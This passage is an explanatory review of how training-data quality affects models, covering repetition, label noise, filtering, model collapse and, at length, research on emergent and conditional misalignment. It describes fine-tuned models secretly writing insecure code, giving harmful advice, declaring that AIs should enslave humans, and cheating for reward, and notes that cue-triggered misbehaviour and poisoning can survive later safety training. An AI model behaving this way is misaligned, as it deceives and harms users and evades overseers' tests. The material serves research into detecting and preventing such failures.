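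Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong find that they do when the amount of text is fixed: the best number of epochs falls from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number barely changes.

Repeating training data too many times makes a model worse. Lovelace and colleagues found that each extra epoch does more damage than the one before, especially when the model is large for its data. They tested their formula for choosing model size and number of epochs with 500 million tokens and a fixed computing budget. The best choice under the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, was a model with 700 million weights trained for ten epochs, while under their formula it was 2.2 billion weights and three epochs. The larger model was less uncertain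 about the next token, equivalent to choosing among 17.7 equally likely tokens rather than 20.4 for the smaller model.

Some of the damage from repeating data can be avoided. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, a much stronger penalty on large weights reduced it by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate that their own technique, which hides random parts of the text during training, helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data. These results are more favourable to repetition than Qiu and colleagues' guarantees, which were best after about one epoch.

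### Wrong labels that average out

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added increasing numbers of randomly labelled images to correctly labelled ones. For handwritten digits, they went up to 100 random labels for each correct one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. A network trained on these data still classified 91% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, the best network reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one.

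The network could learn from such data because the errors were spread evenly across the digits. Among 101 labels for images of a 7, about 11 were "7", while each other digit appeared only about 10 times. The network minimises its loss by predicting the most common label. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, every label was random, so images of the same kind had no most common label to learn, and the network could only memorise.

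A network needs more data when some labels are random. With ten random labels for each correct one, Rolnick and colleagues needed 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on digits. With fifty, they needed 10,000. Including the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or 23 times. Angluin and Laird's rule, under which the number of examples grows with the inverse square of the gap that the noise leaves, predicts an increase of (51/11)², or about 21 times. The match is surprisingly close, but two rounded figures are a weak test of the rule.

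Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given enough data, certain networks can tolerate wrong labels in any share below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of categories and the errors are spread evenly across the other categories. For ten digits the limit is 90%, just above the share of wrong labels in Rolnick and colleagues' noisiest data, which was about 89%.

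The harm also depended on the kind of image. When Rolnick and colleagues gave random labels to images of static instead of CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy did not fall. Mislabelled photographs from a related dataset did about half as much harm as those from CIFAR-10 itself. A network can apparently keep bad examples separate from the task if they look different enough from the real ones.

### Wrong labels that a model learns

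Rolnick and colleagues also tried concentrating the errors on particular wrong digits. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, this made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Beyond that point, the network's best prediction is the wrong label, and more data would make the network more confident in it. The nervous labellers in the toy case got only 6% of all labels wrong but still taught the wrong rule, because their errors fell on one kind of request. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

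The same distinction applies to training with reward, where an automatic checker often decides whether an answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a checker's errors random if answers that are equally right or wrong have the same chance of being misjudged, whatever the question and whatever else the answer contains. It calls them systematic if they depend on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

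Suppose a checker randomly rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so training still favours right answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses this difference, here 0.7, to measure how far a checker is from guessing. Now suppose a second checker's only mistake is to accept any answer containing the phrase "as required". If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, this checker looks far more accurate than the other. But a model that learns to include the phrase every time will earn full reward without solving anything.

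*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found in controlled experiments that systematic errors could slow training, stop it from improving the model further, or make performance collapse, depending on the type of error.

Two other papers have titles that state opposite conclusions. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added errors to the results of software tests that scored a model's programs. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used training problems with wrong reference answers, and checked that these answers were wrong, since correct ones among them could make noise look harmless. The results may be compatible. Random mistakes that a checker makes independently on each attempt at a problem tend to cancel out, whereas a wrong reference answer skews the scoring of every attempt in the same way.

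### Filtering text from the web

Most pretraining text has no labels, so developers judge its quality by signs such as repetition or garbled sentences, and they usually discard most of what they collect. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether such filtering helps. They applied five filters to a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The last column of the table shows how many epochs it would take to train on 10 billion tokens.

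| Text | Share kept | Epochs in 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 15 |
| Contains common English words | 50.4% | 30 |
| Not too repetitive | 45.3% | 33 |
| Classified as English | 28.2% | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar filters) | 13% | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (also removes duplicates and scores quality) | 2.1% | 710 |

The unfiltered text produced the worst models when computing power was limited and the best when there was enough of it, although Mohri and colleagues tested the models on relatively clean text. Only models with at least 330 million weights, trained for many steps, did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. A model with 15 million weights seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered text than on the more loosely filtered versions.

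The table suggests that this is because, at the same computing budget, a model trained on heavily filtered data sees the same text many more times, and repetition eventually does harm. Developers who have more text than their computing budget lets them use don't face this trade-off and still benefit from filtering. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would produce a better model than training on the RefinedWeb selection at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and they extrapolated the prediction from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

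They also deliberately added two kinds of junk text: made-up words in random order, and real web pages with the words shuffled. Large models still performed well with both. With enough training, models with 330 million weights did better when the data included shuffled pages, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, the most extreme mixture. The model trained on that mixture was still improving when training ended. Mohri and colleagues point out that if someone shuffles "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still appear together.

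They expect false statements to be different. A model of any size should learn the wrong capital if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. Such statements seem to be fairly rare on the web. For exam questions on astronomy, a search of Common Crawl found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. The search covered only a few subjects, and a language model judged the documents. But the pattern matches the experiments on labels, where a network could ignore noise that looked different from the task but learned an error once it appeared more often than the correct label.

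### When toxic text helps

Developers also filter out text they don't want a model to imitate. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing the most toxic 9% of a large text collection reduced a combined measure of toxic output by about 18%, but also made the model about 1% worse at identifying toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested what happens when developers add toxic text to the pretraining data and correct the model afterwards. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One method, steering, finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from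 it while the model writes. The table shows how toxic the models' output was, on a scale from 0 to 100, in response to prompts about minority groups.

| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

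Without correction, adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic, as expected. When any of the corrections was applied, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it, though the difference was small for supervised fine-tuning. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fairest comparison may be between a weakly steered model trained with 4chan text and a strongly steered model trained without it. The weakly steered model was less toxic and remained better at predicting ordinary text.

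Li and colleagues think that a network trained on little toxic text represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those concepts too. They expect more toxic text to make the representation more separate and therefore easier to suppress. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity from a model's internal activity slightly more accurately when its training data included 4chan text. Steering worked best with 10% toxic text and DPO with 15%. Beyond those levels, the corrected models became more toxic again.

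The study used small models and covered only one kind of bad text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied text about how AI systems behave, reports results consistent with the finding that some toxic text is useful. It still recommends filtering out especially harmful examples of model behaviour in some cases.

Whether to filter out harmful text depends on what developers want to achieve. A model has to recognise insults to avoid them, but developers may want it to know nothing about building a weapon. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is safer for dangerous capabilities because later safeguards are unreliable, but concedes that it is hard to do well for information with both good and bad uses. Toxic pretraining text is useful only if a later stage corrects its effects, and harmful examples in fine-tuning can make a model much worse.

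### Small sets of good demonstrations

Some researchers have fine-tuned models on very little data. The best-known example is LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Its makers fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, they hypothesised that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that a small amount of fine-tuning is enough to draw it out. According to *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), 750 of the pairs came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and LIMA's makers wrote the other 250 themselves. They chose the examples for diversity and a consistent style.

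*LIMI* (2025) applied the idea to agents with only 78 examples. Its model scored 73.5% on a test of agent tasks, while a model trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset scored 47.8%. Models trained on two other datasets, with 260 and 7,610 examples, scored 39.2% and 33.7%. The ranking did not follow dataset size, but the datasets also differed in their sources and tasks, so the comparison can't show that careful selection made the difference. A better test would compare the 78 examples with 78 chosen at random from the same source.

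Repetition also seems to do less harm during fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when developers teach a model to reason at length, training repeatedly on a small set of examples works better than using a larger set.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues, however, that small, high-quality sets lack the diversity needed for pretraining, and that filters are useful mainly because they remove large amounts of bad text. A thousand good demonstrations can be enough in fine-tuning because the model has already seen an enormous variety of text. But a few bad demonstrations can do a lot of damage, as Baines and colleagues' conflicting examples did.

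### Learning from other models' output

The web contains more and more text written by language models, and later models will learn from it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) warned that this could lead to model collapse, in which each generation of models is worse than the one before. In the simplest case, developers train the first model on human text and each later model only on text generated by its predecessor.

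Suppose the human text has 1,000 sentences, and two of them mention a rare disease. A first model that learns the frequencies perfectly will mention the disease in 0.2% of its sentences. If it generates 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.998^1000, or about 14%. In that case, neither the second model, trained on those sentences, nor any later model can learn about the disease. Otherwise, the number of mentions drifts up and down from one generation to the next and may still reach zero. After five generations, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 54%. For a disease with 20 mentions in the human text, that chance takes more than 50 generations to reach 50%.

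This agrees with *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), which proves that the time until the models forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Rare words therefore disappear first, even if every model learns perfectly. Real models make this worse because they tend to leave rare content out of what they generate, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes.

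*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated text to the old data instead of replacing the old data with it. In the example, if none of the 1,000 generated sentences mentions the disease, 2 of the 2,000 sentences in the combined data still do, so the next model can learn about it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that this works under certain assumptions. It also constructs cases in which models collapse arbitrarily quickly even though developers keep all the data, but these cases are artificial and require that tiny changes in a model's settings greatly change its output.

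By 2026, researchers broadly agreed about the two extremes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models learn only from generated data, and a high enough share of real data as the main protection against it. In the simplified setting of *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

Part of the remaining dispute is over what counts as collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that researchers use several definitions, so the same result can count as collapse under one and not under another. Suppose a model's error rises for a few generations and then levels off at twice what it would have been with human text. Under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), this would still be collapse even though the error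 stopped rising, because the definition compares the error with what the same amount of natural data would have given.

The simplest case also differs from what developers do. They keep their human text, and they often check or rewrite generated text before using it, which can add information the generating model would not have supplied alone. Claude's rewritten advice in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments is an example. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model entirely on synthetic data, but training one model this way is very different from repeating the process for many generations without checking the output.

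The loss of rare cases is harder to dismiss, because a model can lose them without its average score falling. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined individual skills in Llama-3-8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. On school mathematics problems, the model's strong skills could improve further while its weak ones got worse. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the same could happen to languages and dialects with little written text, since generated text can easily outweigh what people have written and collecting more is expensive.

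## Experiments with small amounts of harmful training data

Random label errors mostly make a model worse at the labelled task, but examples of harmful conduct can also change how it behaves in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, the user asked for ordinary code without mentioning security, and the assistant responded with code containing a security flaw that it did not disclose.

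As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, recommended illegal acts or declared that AIs should enslave humans. Broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment.

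The figure of 20% depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was only 6% on a longer list of 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance. In most of these studies, a second language model judges the answers, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is harmful but makes sense. Rates from studies with different questions or judges are therefore hard to compare.

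Training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports causes the same effect as training on insecure code, and the effect is not limited to GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues found that it was nearly absent in weaker recent models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. It also occurred in a model that had only been through pretraining, so it does not depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

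### The same code, requested for a class

Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users asked for security flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code.

The responses were the same in both sets, so their content alone cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. Examples in which a teacher asks for flawed code fit the rule "help the user". If nobody asks for the flaws, the same responses no longer fit that rule, but they do fit "harm the user without saying so".

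Another control makes it less likely that fine-tuning had just weakened the model's safety training. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

### Do good examples dilute bad ones?

Harmful examples in real training data are usually mixed with many more good ones. Early results were reassuring. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code.

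Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, with up to 90% insecure code. On the standard questions, every model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. They then asked the same questions but told the models to write the answer as text inside a Python template, which resembles the format of the insecure code. With this instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

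With 90% insecure code, the rate under this instruction was 25.0%, so cutting the share to 20% reduced the effect very little. The reduction was larger for GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 43.3% to 31.2%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because it appears only when the prompt contains a cue from the harmful training data. They still found some in models trained on 5% insecure code.

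The good and bad examples in these mixtures looked very different, which might have made it easy for the model to tell them apart. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also tried a dataset of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But it gave some to questions that mentioned fishing or the sea, even when they weren't about recipes. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

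Training on good examples after the insecure code worked better than mixing the two. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. Under the coding instruction it fell to 0.41%, far below the rates for the mixtures but still about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original model's rate was zero. The remaining misaligned answers were concentrated on two of the eight questions, so a developer who asked only the other six would have seen little sign of a problem.

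More of the effect may survive in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models had learned to cheat for reward. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. Claude had shown a similar gap between chat and agentic work because its safety data lacked tools.

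*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that when someone plants harmful text in pretraining data, the number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the data.

### The teaching examples again

The teaching examples also contain a cue, the statement that the code is for a class. Dubiński and colleagues asked models trained on those examples the standard questions, placed inside a similar statement. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the statement and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either case. GPT-4o's rate with the statement was only 0.3%.

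A legitimate purpose therefore prevents less misalignment than the original control suggested. It still makes a large difference in the GPT models, since undisclosed flaws led to frequent misalignment on the plain questions and requested flaws did not. Nadaf found much weaker evidence of this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model. Versions trained on undisclosed flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for versions trained on the teaching examples. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the flaws were undisclosed, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both datasets.

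Developers use the same idea deliberately in inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, to make the model less likely to behave that way without the instruction. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used this method in training Claude. In their experiments, it greatly reduced misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the instruction became a cue for misaligned behaviour. Harmless instructions with a similar form sometimes had the same effect, including some that meant the opposite.

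Training on written reasoning as well as answers weakened the cue's effect. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, learned to give false answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. The instruction later produced misaligned answers to other questions 6.3% of the time when the training data contained only answers, and 3.1% of the time when it also included the reasoning.

### What the good examples left out

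*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation. Suppose a dataset contains bad medical advice and good answers to general requests. A medical context then appears only with bad answers, so the rule "misbehave when the user mentions a medical matter" fits every example. Adding more good answers to general requests can't rule this out, because none of them shows good behaviour in a medical context.

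One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 5,400 examples of bad advice about security, law or medicine, plus good examples equal to 20% of that number. In one version, half of the good examples were general requests with good answers. The other half were copies with the same answers, but with a sentence added to each request in which a user describes their situation. These sentences came from the bad-advice prompts, so a sentence about somebody's illness might come before a request for help with an essay.

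The table gives misalignment on broad questions that follow a sentence about a situation in the relevant field.

| Good examples added | Security | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General requests | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them repeated unchanged | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half repeated with sentences from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half repeated with sentences from the bad-advice prompts | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

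General requests lowered misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6% when the extra sentence was left out before the question. A developer who tested only these plain questions would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The last row supports the explanation because its copies are bias-conflicting examples, which pair the cue with good behaviour. But sentences from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement. Much of the gap was apparently more general than a lack of medical or legal contexts. The good data also contained too few requests that began with a description of the user's situation.

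The method also helped when only 10% of the original data was harmful, reducing misalignment when the cue was present from 7.5–18.3% to 2.0–4.1%. Even with the method, models trained entirely on bad advice still gave bad advice in the field they were trained on more than 92% of the time. Mai and Kaczér tested only one model, and their method covers only cues that appear in the fine-tuning prompts.

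Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that good examples without the cue can even strengthen its effect. In one test, a model trained only on examples of cheating, all with the same instruction, gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When most of the examples were good ones without the instruction, the rate was 15.7%. The researchers suggest that the model is less likely to connect the cue with the misbehaviour when every example contains it, because there are no good examples without the cue for contrast.

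Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They sorted data by subject (medicine, finance or sport) and by task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful responses from one combination of subject and task, then on good responses from another. Good data from almost any combination reduced misalignment on broad questions to nearly zero, so the good examples did not have to match the harmful ones. However, the broad questions contained no deliberate cues from the harmful data. The models trained on 10,000 good conversations had also looked safe until Dubiński and colleagues added such a cue.

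### Why the lesson spreads

Missing contexts help to explain where misbehaviour survives, but a model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that models can learn only the narrow task, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution. This preference for the general solution is an inductive bias, like those that lead models to learn a simple cue instead of the intended feature. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict them.

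One explanation for the preference is that the model already has a representation of a harmful character, or persona, from the text it learned to predict. Strengthening that persona would make the harmful examples more likely and also change the model's answers to everything else. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features representing such personas in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and weakening them in misaligned models brought behaviour almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

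Nadaf identified a persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, first after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects.

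Nadaf then removed this component from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random component of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the component to a model that had received no harmful training produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%.

These two results are good evidence that the component can cause broad misalignment. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment can't show that the persona causes the model to generalise from a narrow lesson to other subjects. Removing the component only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment. All these results come from one model, which had already been trained as an assistant, so the persona may not have come from pretraining.

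### Generalization that fades with distance

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread is ordinary generalization. They took 822 user requests that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning the model on harmful data, they measured how far its internal representation of each request was from the average representation of the harmful training prompts. After fine-tuning, they scored how harmful its answers were.

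Requests closer to the training data received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the mean correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models without harmful fine-tuning. The correlation is probably weaker for individual requests, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 requests at similar distances and used the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation.

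The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the substance the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on the usual questions, which look more like requests for advice than requests for code. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another subject than to another task on the same subject. A model trained on bad medical tutoring is therefore more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarise medical texts badly.

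Li and colleagues also present evidence against a general evil persona. When they merely instructed models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the insecure code. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from the internal activity of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. This raised the second model's misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered it to 1.3%.

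These results are evidence against a single universal persona, but a model could have several, and different data could strengthen different ones. Distance also does not explain everything. When Li and colleagues rephrased a question or added a random fragment of text to the end, the harmfulness of the answer could change a great deal, and distance did not reliably predict the effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reach a position between the two accounts. They used a model's representations of questions before harmful fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were afterwards. But different harmful datasets led the model to misbehave on different questions, so the original model did not determine everything.

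### Which examples do the damage

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to a model's misalignment. After fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

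Paulo and colleagues also reproduced roughly the full effect with a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that a small share of harmful data can leave a large conditional effect, so filters that catch most harmful examples may not be enough.

A filter that scores harmfulness might miss the most influential training examples. These tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but these traits explained only part of their influence. The ranking of examples by influence also differed between models. For advice about cars, the correlation between two models' rankings was usually 0.3–0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Training the same model repeatedly gave rankings that correlated at 0.75–0.85. Developers therefore can't assume that examples that did little harm to one model will do little harm to another.

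### Telling the explanations apart

The persona and distance accounts could both be partly right. A persona would explain why a model that learned from poisoned fish recipes misbehaves in so many ways once a user mentions fishing, and distance would explain why the misbehaviour depends on that mention. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn "conditional personas" as well as general changes in behaviour.

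Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the rival accounts make different predictions but rest on different models, datasets and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against each other. They built a common benchmark with eight models, 13 harmful datasets and separate scores for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could score very differently on each kind. This is some evidence against the idea of a single evil persona, though they trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

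A more decisive experiment would remove the persona but leave the model's tendency to write insecure code intact, which Nadaf's method did not do. If the model then behaved well on everything else, the persona would be what spreads the misbehaviour to other subjects. If it still misbehaved on requests similar to the training data, ordinary generalization would explain at least that misbehaviour.

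Researchers could also compare datasets that are equally far from the test questions but differ in apparent intent. The persona account predicts more misalignment from undisclosed flaws than from requested ones, while an account based on distance alone predicts no difference. The existing teaching control is close to this test, but its prompts differ from the originals, so their distances from the test questions may differ too.

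Comparing which examples influence each model most is another way to test the two accounts. The persona account predicts that these are the examples that most strengthen the model's persona, while the distance account predicts that they are the ones closest to the questions on which the model later misbehaves. Either account would also have to explain why the same piece of bad career advice has a large effect on one model and a small effect on another.

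## Audits of datasets and of released language models

An auditor looks for faults in a dataset or model that somebody else made. These faults occurred in practice and were not planted for a test. Researchers who plant a cue or fine-tune a model on insecure code know what they changed, but an auditor usually has no faultless version for comparison. An audit alone therefore rarely proves what caused a fault or what harm it does.

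### Wrong labels in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten of the most widely used test sets. One of them, QuickDraw, has 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so the researchers used trained models to flag labels that might be wrong.

Northcutt and colleagues first collected predictions for each example from a model that had not trained on it. They used these to estimate how often examples of one category are given another's label, since people mistake a tiger for a cheetah more often than for a CD player. From this they estimated the number of errors in each test set and flagged that many examples, starting with those where the model's predictions most strongly favoured a different label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or each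 example in a random sample of them for the two largest sets. The workers could choose the original label, the model's label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three workers chose the original label.

| Test set | Flagged | Errors among those checked | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
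| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6.8 million | 75% | 10.1% |

The average error rate across all ten sets was at least 3.3%. Experts also examined ImageNet pictures that the method had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them, which would bring ImageNet's total to about 20%.

Some of these labels are not plainly wrong. The workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428 of ImageNet's 2,916 confirmed errors. For the rest, they judged that both labels fit or that neither did, or they could not agree. Among the unflagged pictures, the experts found a clearly better label for 3.2% and judged that both labels fit 9.1%. Much of the 20% therefore comes from allowing only one label per picture.

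Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on pictures whose original label was clearly wrong, the corrected labels nearly reversed the order. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Larger networks had apparently learned some of the labellers' habitual mistakes, and the original labels marked them correct for repeating those mistakes.

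The comparison is not quite fair, because a picture entered this group only if the workers confirmed the alternative label suggested by another network, ResNet-50. This favours ResNet-50 and perhaps its close relative ResNet-18. Still, the result fits the experiments in which networks ignored scattered errors but learned consistent ones. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of clearly mislabelled pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50 on corrected labels, and a developer with only the original labels would then choose the wrong model.

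In some benchmarks, annotation errors already affect how systems are ranked. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examines systems that turn questions into database queries and reports only a weak correlation between their rankings before and after correction.

### Why hard tests collect bad questions

When models do well on a test, its makers may build a harder one from the questions that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines how this concentrates label errors. Suppose 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong. A model that gets 90% of the correctly labelled questions right fails 970 of them. It matches the wrong label on 5% of the mislabelled questions, so it is marked wrong on the other 285. If the makers keep only the questions marked wrong, 285 of the 1,255 labels are wrong, or 23%. If the model gets 98% of the correctly labelled questions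 right, the share rises to 59%.

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark asks models to fix problems in real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken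 ones, perhaps because some tests accept incomplete work.

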